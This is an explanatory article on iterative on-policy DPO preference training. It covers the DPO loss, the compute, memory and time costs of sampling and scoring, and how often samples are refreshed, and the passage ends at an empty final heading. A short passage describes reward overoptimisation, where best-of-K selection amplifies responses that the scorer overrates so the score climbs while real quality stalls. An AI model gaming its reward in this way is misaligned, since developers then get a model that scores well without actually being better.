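# Costs and Pitfalls of Iterative On-Policy Preference Training: Sampling, Scoring and Reward Hacking

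## How the loop of sampling, labelling and updating works

Iterative on-policy preference training fine-tunes a large language model in repeated rounds. In each round the current model writes several responses to every prompt in a set, a person or another model marks which responses are better, and an update makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The updated model then writes the responses for the next round. Developers of chat models apply the method after pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training normally starts from the model that SFT produces, called the SFT checkpoint.

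Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it writes response y when given prompt x. Training responses are *on-policy* if the current policy, or a very recent copy of it, wrote them. The *scorer* is whatever supplies the labels.

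### One prompt through one round

For a single prompt, a round runs as follows.

1. The policy writes K responses. Random sampling makes them differ.
2. The scorer grades or compares them.
3. The training code keeps the best and the worst as a preference pair, one labelled chosen and the other rejected.
4. A loss function, here DPO, adjusts the policy's weights on that pair, together with pairs from many other prompts.
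5. The updated policy replaces the model that wrote the samples, and the next round starts.

Suppose the prompt asks why the sea is salty, K is 4, and the scorer returns 2.1, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.4. The response scoring 2.1 becomes the chosen one, the response scoring −0.4 becomes the rejected one, and the other two go unused. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, followed this rule with K = 4. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, also paired the best response with the worst for open-ended questions. For mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, they picked the chosen response at random from the correct ones and the rejected response at random from the incorrect ones. They skipped problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect, because these gave no pair.

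Scores like those in the example come from a *reward model*, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it on pairs that people have already compared, and they connect scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

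Here r(A) is the reward of response A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices people actually made. With scores of 2.1 and −0.4, the gap is 2.5 and the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response is 92%. With scores of 2.1 and 1.2, the gap is 0.9 and the chance is 71%. Adding ten to every score leaves these predictions the same because they depend only on the gap.

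A *judge model* can replace the reward model. It is a general language model prompted to grade or compare responses, and it needs no training run of its own. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, a 2024 method in which the policy generates two responses at each training iteration and a judge model picks the better one.

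### The DPO loss, term by term

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, turns the pair into an update. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the objective that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already used, which is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, πref)

The *reference model*, πref, is a frozen model, normally the SFT checkpoint. *KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from it, and is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/πref(y|x) over responses that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model would rarely write. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to its training data, and because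 without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling requires a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to estimate in practice. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to give the reward in terms of the policy: r equals β log(π/πref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. With w for the chosen (winning) response and l for the rejected (losing) one, the loss for a pair is

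loss = −log σ( β log(π(w|x)/πref(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/πref(l|x)) )

The fraction π(w|x)/πref(w|x) compares the chosen response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, the logarithm of this fraction starts at zero and becomes positive if training makes the chosen response more likely. The fraction π(l|x)/πref(l|x) makes the same comparison for the rejected response. Subtracting its logarithm from the first and multiplying by β gives a margin in favour of the chosen response. The function σ converts this margin into a probability, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low.

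At the start both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If a few updates raise the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lower the rejected response's by 3, then with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss drops to 0.47. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of the next update, pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down with a weight of one minus σ. The weight on this pair therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.38. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the largest weights. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

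To bring the probability to 90%, the margin must reach 2.2, which takes a combined shift of 22 in log-probability at β = 0.1 but 73 at β = 0.03. A larger β therefore requires a smaller shift to reach the same loss. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, it can fall while the chosen response becomes *less* likely, provided that the rejected one falls faster. Some developers add a term to keep the chosen response's probability from falling. Lanchantin and colleagues tried this and saw no benefit, since the chosen responses in their runs had not lost much probability without it.

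Because β log(π/πref) behaves as a reward, a DPO-trained policy contains an implicit reward model and can in principle label its own samples. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that this implicit model is less accurate than a separate reward model on unfamiliar data. Most of the loops discussed here use an external scorer.

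Developers differ on what carries over to the next round. Xu and colleagues first trained on 10,000 human-labelled pairs, used the resulting model to answer 20,000 fresh prompts, and then trained again from the SFT checkpoint on both the old and new pairs. Others continue from the latest weights. The reference model can stay fixed, as in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), or be replaced each round by the previous round's policy.

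### One scale from offline to online

The main styles of training differ in how often they perform step 5. Lanchantin and colleagues place them on a single scale, the *sync interval* s, which is the number of weight updates between refreshes of the model that generates the samples.

| Style | Sync interval | Who writes the training responses |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | s = ∞ | The starting model or some other source, before training begins |
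| A few large rounds | One or more full passes through the prompts | The policy as it stood at the end of the previous round |
| Semi-online | Typically 5 to 100 updates | A copy of the policy a few updates old |
| Fully online | s = 1 | The current policy |

The boundaries depend on the size of the prompt set. In the instruction-following runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, 32 updates made a full pass through the 1,000 prompts. A value of s that counts as semi-online for a large dataset would therefore cover several rounds' worth of data there. Papers also use the names inconsistently. Some call any training in rounds "online", even when a round lasts a week, and others use "iterative" and "semi-online" interchangeably.

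### How PPO and GRPO differ

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in early RLHF systems, also samples, scores and updates. So does Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO now common in training reasoning models. Unlike DPO, both update the model to maximise the score. The version of GRPO that Lanchantin and colleagues used subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score. The four answers about the sea have a mean of 0.8, so they receive 1.3, 0.4, −0.5 and −1.2, and each affects the update in proportion to its value. DPO would use only the top and bottom answers and ignore the size of the gap between their scores. It would treat scores of 2.1 and 2.0 the same as 2.1 and −0.4, which protects it from a badly scaled reward model but also makes it treat a near-tie as a clear win.

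PPO takes its baseline from a value network, an additional model that predicts the reward to come. Including this network, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts four models in memory for classic RLHF and two for DPO. The count of two is for offline DPO. Training in rounds also needs a scorer, although it can finish scoring before the update begins.

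The algorithms also differ in how well they work with old samples. PPO weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the copy that generated it, and clips this ratio to limit the correction. In practice, this restricts PPO to a few updates between refreshes. Systems that generate and train at the same time extend this limit. *DORA* (2026) presents one such system for GRPO, which caps how many versions a sample may lag behind the policy. The ratio in DPO always has the reference model in the denominator, whichever model generated the response, so DPO can run at any value of s. However, Lanchantin and colleagues point out that DPO has no theoretical guarantee about how much a lower loss raises the expected reward.

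### Why a fixed dataset goes stale

DPO can train on old samples, but they become less informative as the policy changes. The original method of Rafailov and colleagues assumes that the pairs come from the reference model, which is also the starting policy, so at the first update they contain the policy's own typical good and bad answers. A thousand updates later, the policy may almost never write either response in a given pair. Training it to prefer one over the other more strongly then affects its output only indirectly, through generalisation, and the pairs contain none of the mistakes it has picked up since. Xiong and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that offline methods can reach the best policy only with data that cover the whole space of possible responses, which is exponentially large.

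If the scorer is a reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the offline policy, fresh samples bring no new human judgement, so it is not obvious that they should help. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested this case with a close relative of DPO, using the same loss and hyperparameters and changing only the source of the responses. Online training performed better at equal KL divergence. The offline policies were better at telling good responses from bad in a fixed test set but worse at writing good ones, which fits the account above, in which they learn to rank text that they do not themselves produce. Wider coverage and higher quality in the offline data did not convincingly explain the gap, but offline data generated close to the starting policy did improve results. The experiments used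 a simulated judge and models below the state of the art of the time, so they support this explanation but do not prove it.

Even when the responses are fresh, the reward model can be out of date, because it learnt from earlier responses. As updates change the policy, the reward model has to grade responses that differ from those it was trained on, a mismatch that Lin and colleagues call response shift. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured how much harder this grading becomes. Their final preference model (another name for a reward model) agreed with human choices on 74% of pairs from their base models, 70% of pairs from models with an added best-of-several filter, and 67% of pairs from the policies of later rounds.

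### From weekly human labels to automatic rounds

The practice grew out of RLHF with regularly refreshed human data. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) traces it to Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 and to Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022. Bai's team had crowdworkers compare answers from its latest policies, mixed the new comparisons with the old, and retrained both the preference model and the policy roughly every week. The team deployed several snapshots at once to get varied data, because reinforcement learning narrows the range of a policy's answers. DPO, introduced in May 2023 as an offline method, made the update much simpler. That December, Xu and colleagues at Meta used DPO in a loop and called the method Iterative DPO. Xiong and colleagues, most of them at the University of Illinois, independently developed a DPO loop the same month. A reward model could now label each new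 batch, so there was no need to wait each week for crowdworkers.

Automatic labelling did not remove the expense of each round. Every round requires computation to generate responses and update the weights, as well as labels from people or models. The second round of Xu and colleagues, small by current standards, required 80,000 responses and 80,000 scores to produce 20,000 pairs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes an offline substitute because repeated generation and annotation are expensive. Each round also exposes the policy to the scorer's errors again. Picking the highest-scoring of K responses favours those that the scorer overrates. The update makes such responses more common, and the next round samples from the updated policy. Over enough rounds, this can lead to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising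 while true quality stalls or falls.

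## What one round costs in computation

The computation in a round depends mostly on how many tokens (words or parts of words) each model handles. A model with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations for each token it processes or generates, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N operations per token. The forward pass, which produces the model's predictions, takes 2N, and the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes 4N. These estimates leave out attention, the mechanism that compares tokens with one another, but it adds little at ordinary text lengths. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same 6N rule and puts attention at about 2% of the total computation in its pre-training runs.

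### Operations for one prompt

This example assumes a policy and a reward model with 8 billion parameters each, a 200-token prompt, 500-token responses and K = 8.

Sampling takes 8,400N. The policy uses 400N to process the prompt once and 8,000N to generate eight 500-token responses. It processes the prompt only once because the generation software stores the intermediate results in a *key-value cache*, which all eight responses can use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this sharing in vLLM, a widely used program for generating text. Without sharing, the policy would process the prompt eight times and sampling would take 11,200N.

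Scoring a prompt's eight responses takes 11,200N FLOPs. For each response, the reward model processes the prompt and response together, 700 tokens in all, and outputs a score after a single forward pass.

The reference model's forward pass takes 2,800N floating-point operations, since it processes only the chosen and rejected responses, each with the prompt, or 2 × 700 tokens.

The update takes 6N for each of the same 1,400 tokens, or 8,400N in total. With the reference pass included, training on one pair takes 11,200N.

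For a prompt of P tokens, responses of R tokens and a scorer with M parameters, the general formula is

operations per prompt = 2N(P + KR) + 2MK(P + R) + 16N(P + R)

The three terms are sampling, scoring, and the reference pass with the update. In the example they add up to 30,800N, or 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, per prompt, and 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations for 20,000 prompts. Sampling and scoring take up nearly two-thirds of the total because DPO discards six of the eight responses before training. GRPO would train on all eight, and its update alone would take 33,600N operations per prompt.

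*Planner-R1* (2025) puts the peak rate of one GPU at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the rating of NVIDIA's H100. At that speed, the whole round would take 83 minutes on a single GPU. Real programs run far below the peak, especially during sampling.

### Why sampling takes most of the time

Sampling accounts for only 27% of the operations in the example, yet it usually takes longer than everything else combined. The policy has to write its tokens one after another, since each depends on those before it. As *ReaL* (2024) explains, every decoding step feeds in only the latest token. To process that one token, the GPU still has to fetch all the model's weights from memory. *EfficientRollout* (2026) gives the usual approximation for the time this takes:

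time ≈ the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ arithmetic rate)

The weights of an 8B model occupy 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds, about 1/300 as long, and the processor is idle for the rest of the step.

Generating many responses at once is more efficient because the GPU can use each read of the weights for all of them. By this arithmetic, 15 simultaneous responses would use 5% of the GPU's peak rate and 30 would use 10%. With larger batches, the GPU must also read more cache, since each response has its own. In a model with the layout of Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token. By the end of the example's responses, a batch of 256 would have about 23 GB of cache, more than the size of the weights.

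Batches also shrink as responses finish. In the reinforcement-learning workload that *Beat the long tail* (2025) profiled, the number of responses still in progress fell sharply after about 100 decoding steps. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports a case in which the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the sampling phase. Those systems wait for the longest response before every update. A DPO loop with large rounds can start a new response whenever one ends, because it has many queued prompts (enough for 160,000 responses in the example). It waits for the longest responses only at the end of each round, so refreshing the samples less often also reduces unused GPU capacity.

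Scoring and training avoid the problem because the responses already exist. The GPU can process all the tokens of many responses in parallel, so one fetch of the weights serves thousands of tokens. This is why *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a scalar reward model as considerably less demanding to run than generation, even though it performs more operations than sampling in the example.

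Suppose sampling achieves 5% of the GPU's peak rate and everything else achieves 40%. Dividing each operation count by its fraction gives 168,000N for sampling and 56,000N for the rest, so sampling takes 75% of the time. The round then needs about 10 GPU-hours, 7.5 of them for sampling.

### How well the 5% and 40% hold up

Engineers call these percentages *model FLOPs utilisation* (MFU), which is the arithmetic the model needs divided by the arithmetic the hardware could have done in the same time. MFU differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that when memory is the bottleneck, the displayed figure can stay high while the useful arithmetic falls.

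For generation, *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured about 10% utilisation on one H100 with vLLM's batching, and 3.3% for a smaller model of 1.7 billion parameters. Without batching, the figures were between 0.1% and 0.3%. These were audio models, but the measurements suggest that 5% is plausible for text. The 40% looks optimistic compared with the 21% that the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives for pre-training on NVIDIA's newer B300, or 18% including restarts. Fewer figures are available for preference training itself. *Planner-R1* notes that verl, a common training framework, reports utilisation only for the update, leaving out generation and the reference pass.

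The two percentages affect sampling's share of the time only through their ratio. With 10% for sampling and 21% elsewhere, the share drops to 44%. With 3.3% and 21%, it is 70%.

Timings of complete loops are a better guide. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7B model on 8,000 mathematics problems with four A800 GPUs. Each round took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and one hour of training, so sampling took 67–71% of the time. A program checked the answers, so scoring took almost no time. Without scoring, sampling would take 86% of the time in the worked example. If the paper's rounds resembled the example in K and length, sampling used the hardware about a third as efficiently as training did, rather than an eighth as the example assumes.

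*RollPacker* (2025) found that sampling took about 70% of each step when training a 14B model with GRPO and eight responses per prompt, including on a task where a 7B judge did the scoring. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports more than 68% for a pipeline with all four PPO models. Both algorithms train on every response, so a DPO loop with the same sampler and scorer would do less training per prompt and spend a larger share of its time sampling.

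### Changing K, the length and the scorer

The table varies one feature of the example at a time. GPU-hours are for 20,000 prompts and use the same 5% and 40% assumptions. Operation counts are in units of N, the size of the policy.

| Case | Sampling | Scoring | Reference pass and update | GPU-hours | Sampling's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 8,400 | 11,200 | 11,200 | 10.1 | 75% |
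| K = 2 | 2,400 | 2,800 | 11,200 | 3.7 | 58% |
| K = 16 | 16,400 | 22,400 | 11,200 | 18.5 | 80% |
| Responses of 2,000 tokens | 32,400 | 35,200 | 35,200 | 37.0 | 79% |
| 7B policy, 34B reward model | 8,400 | 54,400 | 11,200 | 13.1 | 51% |
| 8B judge comparing all 28 pairs | 8,400 | 67,200 | 11,200 | 16.4 | 46% |

Each extra response adds the same amount of time to sampling and scoring but none to the update, because each prompt still yields one pair. Doubling K, the number of responses per prompt, from 8 to 16 therefore raises the total hours by 84%.

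Quadrupling the response length multiplies the time by 3.7, which is probably an underestimate because longer responses need more cache and vary more in length, pushing hardware use below the assumed 5%. *History Rhymes* reports that sampling took 84% of the time for a code model and 91% for a mathematics model with a 16,000-token response limit, and more than 95% at limits of 32,000 or above. Preference training often makes responses longer, so one round can increase the computation needed for the next.

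The 34B reward model performs nearly three-quarters of all the operations in its row. But the round takes only about half again as long as it would with a 7B reward model, which would bring it to 8.8 GPU-hours. A large scorer thus adds less running time than its parameter count suggests, if it returns a score after one pass without writing out its reasoning.

Pairwise comparison takes more compute than separate scoring because the number of pairs grows with the square of K. Eight responses form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs. For each pair, the judge reads 1,200 tokens (the prompt and both responses), so comparing all 28 takes six times as much compute as scoring the eight responses separately. If the judge also writes 100 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, this adds another five GPU-hours, because generating tokens is slower than reading them. Running every comparison in both orders, to cancel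 any preference for the response shown first, doubles the judge's compute.

Eight scores are enough if the scorer is a Bradley-Terry reward model. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* notes that the pair with the highest predicted preference probability is then the pair with the largest difference in reward, so the code can skip the other comparisons.

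Comparing two responses directly takes more computation than scoring them separately, but it may be more accurate. *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) argues that a model scoring responses independently misses information it would get from seeing both together. The paper's *difference model* reads the prompt and both responses and predicts the gap in reward. Its output can change with the order of the responses, so training includes a penalty that pushes the two orders towards opposite scores.

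A loop that uses pairwise judgements can avoid most of the 28 comparisons. It can compare the eight responses in four pairs, then run one knockout among the winners to find the best and another among the losers to find the worst. This takes ten comparisons and 24,000N. The method works only if the judge is consistent, because if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, none of the three is the best.

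### A published overhead of 688 times

Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, give a far higher estimate of the computation needed for fresh samples. They report that, for a 7B model with K = 8, offline DPO takes 2.0 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, and online DPO takes 688.3 times as much. They attribute most of this to sampling and report that their own method, which reranks existing data, reduces the overhead about 300-fold.

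The 688 comes from a formula and not from a timed run. Their prompts have 128 tokens, and the full sequence has at most 512. For the cost of sampling one response they write

(128 + 511) × (512 − 128) / (2 × 512) × one forward pass

This is the sum 128 + 129 + … + 511, divided by 512. It counts 128 tokens of processing for the first new token, 129 for the next, and so on, as if the model reprocessed the whole text at every step, so it describes generation without a key-value cache. The formula evaluates to 239.6 forward passes, although Deng and colleagues give 256.

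A cache lets the model write each new token without reprocessing the earlier ones. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the model builds the cache while reading the prompt and reuses it for every later token. Each token then passes through the model once, so writing a 512-token sequence takes about as many operations as one forward pass over it.

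Accounting for a cache lowers the overhead from 688.3 times supervised fine-tuning to about 8 times. Supervised fine-tuning on one example counts as three forward passes, because the backward pass takes as much computation as two. An overhead of 688.3 therefore means 2,065 passes, of which 8 × 256 = 2,048 are for sampling and 17 are for everything else. With a cache, sampling the eight responses takes 8 passes, which brings the total to 25, or about 4 times offline DPO. Deng and colleagues put their method's overhead at 2.1 on the same scale, so its saving shrinks from about 300-fold to about fourfold.

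This changes how worthwhile the fresh samples are. In their tests on Llama 2 7B, the average rate of unsafe responses was 25.7% after offline DPO, 21.4% after their method and 17.1% after online DPO. The drop from 21.4% to 17.1% looks hard to justify at 300 times the computation, but much less so at four times.

Deng and colleagues are still right about wall-clock time, since the 8 sampling passes run much less efficiently than the other 17. If sampling used 5% of the hardware's capacity and the other passes used 40%, the online run would take about 13 times as long as offline DPO. The one direct timing, from the controlled experiments in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, gives a lower ratio. Offline DPO on a 2.8B model took 0.92 hours and iterative DPO took 2.67 hours, or 2.9 times as long. The iterative run also sampled eight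 responses per prompt, and each of its three rounds used a third of the prompts, so both methods saw the same number of prompts in total. The model was small and the dialogues had a single turn, and a larger model or longer answers could give a different ratio.

### Fitting the models in memory

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. Besta and colleagues count the parameters, the gradients, the two running averages the Adam optimiser keeps for each parameter, and the activations (stored intermediate values) as part of training memory. In the common mixed-precision recipe, everything except the activations takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the two averages and a more precise copy of the weight. A frozen model needs only 2 bytes per parameter for its weights.

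For the worked example, this gives 128 GB for the policy in training, 16 GB for the reference model and 16 GB for the reward model, a total of 160 GB before activations and caches. Many systems keep another copy of the policy in the generation software, which adds 16 GB. A typical data-centre GPU such as the H100 has 80 GB, so developers have to split the models across several GPUs. PPO also trains a value network, which would add another 128 GB if it were the same size as the policy.

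Iterative DPO runs its stages in sequence, so it can avoid holding all its models in memory at once. The code can load the policy to sample, replace it with the reward model to score, and then load the reference model. Because the reference model is frozen, the code can compute its two log-probabilities for each pair, store them and unload the model before training begins. Peak memory is then the 128 GB for the policy, plus activations. Besta and colleagues mention that developers often store the reference model at lower numerical precision, which also saves memory.

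Tu and colleagues say their pipeline can run on a single 80 GB GPU in about three days, instead of one day on four. They updated all the parameters of a 7B model, which needs more than 80 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, so a single-GPU run would have to keep some of the training state at lower precision or in the host computer's memory.

Memory also affects speed. *NgramRL* (2026) says the policy, optimiser states, gradients and key-value cache compete for the same memory during training. An 80 GB GPU that holds only the 8B policy for sampling has about 60 GB free, enough for the caches of roughly 650 responses of the example's length. Keeping the reward and reference models loaded as well reduces that to about 300. With a 34B reward model, whose weights take 68 GB, the policy would not fit on the same GPU.

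### Prompts that give no pair

All these costs assume that each prompt yields a usable pair. Problems whose responses are all correct or all incorrect yield none. If the policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that all K responses agree is

pᴷ + (1 − p)ᴷ

With K = 8, the chance that a prompt yields no pair is under 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and 92% when p is 0.99. A prompt without a pair still has to be sampled, so only the update time is saved. If every problem has p = 0.9, each pair takes 1.75 prompts on average, which raises the time per usable pair by about 65% under the 5% and 40% assumptions.

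The waste tends to grow over the rounds if the prompts stay the same, because an improving policy gets more of the problems right every time. Developers can reduce this waste by replacing easy problems with harder ones or by making the sampling more random. Tu and colleagues selected problems from the harder levels of their dataset. Because performance had almost stopped improving after three rounds at a sampling temperature of 0.7, they also increased randomness by raising the temperature to 1.0 for the next two rounds and 1.2 for the last. They credit the more varied responses with further gains.

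This waste is harder to notice with a reward model, because its scores almost never tie exactly, so even eight nearly identical responses yield a pair. Wang and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by the reward gap raised to a power between 0 and 1, so that near-ties count for less. This reduces some of the noise in the update but saves no computation. Dropping near-ties before training would save the 11,200N for the reference pass and the update, but not the 19,600N already used for sampling and scoring.

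## How often the samples need refreshing

The sync interval s is the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model. Sampling takes most of the time in a round, and a longer interval mainly reduces waiting, because the GPUs can generate a large batch of responses at once and can do so while training continues. The drawback is that the responses come from an older copy of the policy. A longer interval does not reduce the number of responses needed. If every update uses new prompts, 1,000 updates with 64 prompts each need responses to 64,000 prompts, whether the sampling model is refreshed after every update or after every hundredth. The computation falls only if training reuses old pairs, as offline DPO does from its second pass through a dataset onwards.

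### Refresh intervals from one update to infinity

Lanchantin and colleagues compared runs that sent new weights to the samplers at different intervals. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model, and used 32 H200 GPUs for training and 8 for sampling. The mathematics runs drew on about 257,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection, with 64 problems per update, and a program checked the answers. The chat runs used 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and lasted 1,500 updates of 32 messages each. An open reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the chat responses.

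The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. Both benchmarks use a judge model, here GPT-4o, to compare each answer with a baseline model's answer. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, which are statistically adjusted for response length.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
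| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO (s = ∞) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO (s = 1) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO (s = 1) | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On Math500, offline DPO gained 6.3 points and fully online DPO gained 11.3. Refreshing the samples every 100 updates, the longest finite interval, gained 11.5, so it had no measurable disadvantage compared with fully online DPO. The standard errors are 1.1 to 1.2 points, but they are based on sampling 50 answers per problem and don't include variation between training runs.

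In mathematics, the semi-online and online runs updated the reference model at each refresh while the offline run kept it fixed, so some of their five-point advantage over offline DPO could come from those updates. The gap was wider in the chat runs, which all kept the reference model fixed. Online DPO gained 30.8 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 7.4 for offline DPO.

Repetition may explain part of the gap between online and offline training on chat. Over 1,500 updates, training uses each of the 1,000 prompts about 48 times. The online run generates new responses each time, whereas an offline run with one pair per prompt would train on the same pair 48 times. Lanchantin and colleagues limited the damage from overfitting by choosing the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward on held-out prompts, but their experiment does not separate the effect of using old responses from the effect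 of repeating them.

The chat scores also don't fully support the claim that a short interval is as good as none. With GPT-4o as the judge, s = 10 trailed online DPO by 7.4 points on ArenaHard, well outside the 95% confidence intervals. With an older judge, GPT-4-1106, s = 10 scored 59.4 and online DPO scored 60.1. On AlpacaEval, s = 5 did worse than both s = 10 and s = 1 under either judge. This looks like variation between runs, since there is no obvious reason for an intermediate interval to be the worst. The paper's text gives average gains over offline DPO of 56.6% on AlpacaEval and 45.6% on ArenaHard, but these figures appear to mix up two columns of scores. Matching each score to its benchmark gives 58% and 44%.

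At s = 100 the chat runs were too unstable to use. This may be because 100 updates make three passes through all the chat prompts, whereas in mathematics they cover 6,400 different problems, about 2.5% of the set. The chat runs also used a β of 0.01, against 0.1 in mathematics, which held the policy less tightly to the reference model. They used a much smaller epsilon too, a constant in the Adam optimiser that keeps updates small when gradients are close to zero. Lanchantin and colleagues found that raising epsilon made sudden collapses less common, so s = 100 might have worked in chat with the mathematics settings.

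Apart from never refreshing the samples, no run tested an interval longer than 100 updates. One pass through the mathematics problems takes about 4,000 updates, so the few large rounds of the original iterative DPO fall in this untested range. The paper on AIPO, a later variant of iterative DPO, found that more rounds with less data in each worked better.

Refreshing the batch helped more than using more pairs or responses from each one. Lanchantin and colleagues tried pairing every correct response with every incorrect one, instead of using one random pair, and saw no substantial change. Increasing GRPO's responses per prompt from 8 to 12 did not help either.

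### Running sampling and training together

In a synchronous loop, the samplers and the trainer take turns, so each is idle while the other works. An asynchronous loop runs both at once on separate GPUs. Suppose the samplers receive new weights every s updates and then generate the responses for the next interval while the trainer works through the previous set. Each response is then between s and 2s − 1 updates old when the trainer reaches it, compared with 0 to s − 1 in a synchronous loop with the same s.

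In the earlier example, a round needs 7.5 GPU-hours of sampling and 2.5 of everything else. With six GPUs for sampling and two for the rest, each stage takes 1.25 hours. A round therefore takes 2.5 hours if the stages run in turn, or 1.25 hours if they overlap, once the first batch is ready. Overlap can at most halve the time of such a loop, and only when the two stages take equally long.

Eight GPUs that all sampled and then all trained would also finish in 1.25 hours if switching took no time and no GPU ever waited. In practice, neither condition holds. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Asynchronous RLHF* that the best programs for generating text are separate from the best programs for training. Switching between them on one GPU is slow or requires complicated conversion, and the generation software occupies some memory throughout. Some GPUs also sit idle until the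 longest response is finished.

A longer interval makes those waits less frequent, even without overlap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that transferring weights infrequently would make it easier to split a run across several data centres.

Choosing from a group of responses brings back some of the delay. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO cannot use any response until the whole group for that prompt is complete, so responses that finish early become more outdated while they wait. DPO has the same problem when it pairs the best of K responses with the worst, because an unfinished response could turn out to be the best or the worst.

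Some systems avoid stopping the samplers. *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented family of models, was trained with samplers that receive new weights in the middle of a response. The samplers keep the key-value cache from the old weights and continue writing, so one response can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes a more regular schedule in which the trainer and samplers work in parallel and exchange data at the end of each training step.

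*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) overlaps sampling and training without letting the samples go stale. The samplers pass each finished response to the trainer, which can start on it while others are still being generated. Training stays strictly on-policy as long as the weights change only after the whole batch is complete. This recovers some idle time, but the trainer still has to wait for the longest response before it can finish its update.

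### What old responses cost

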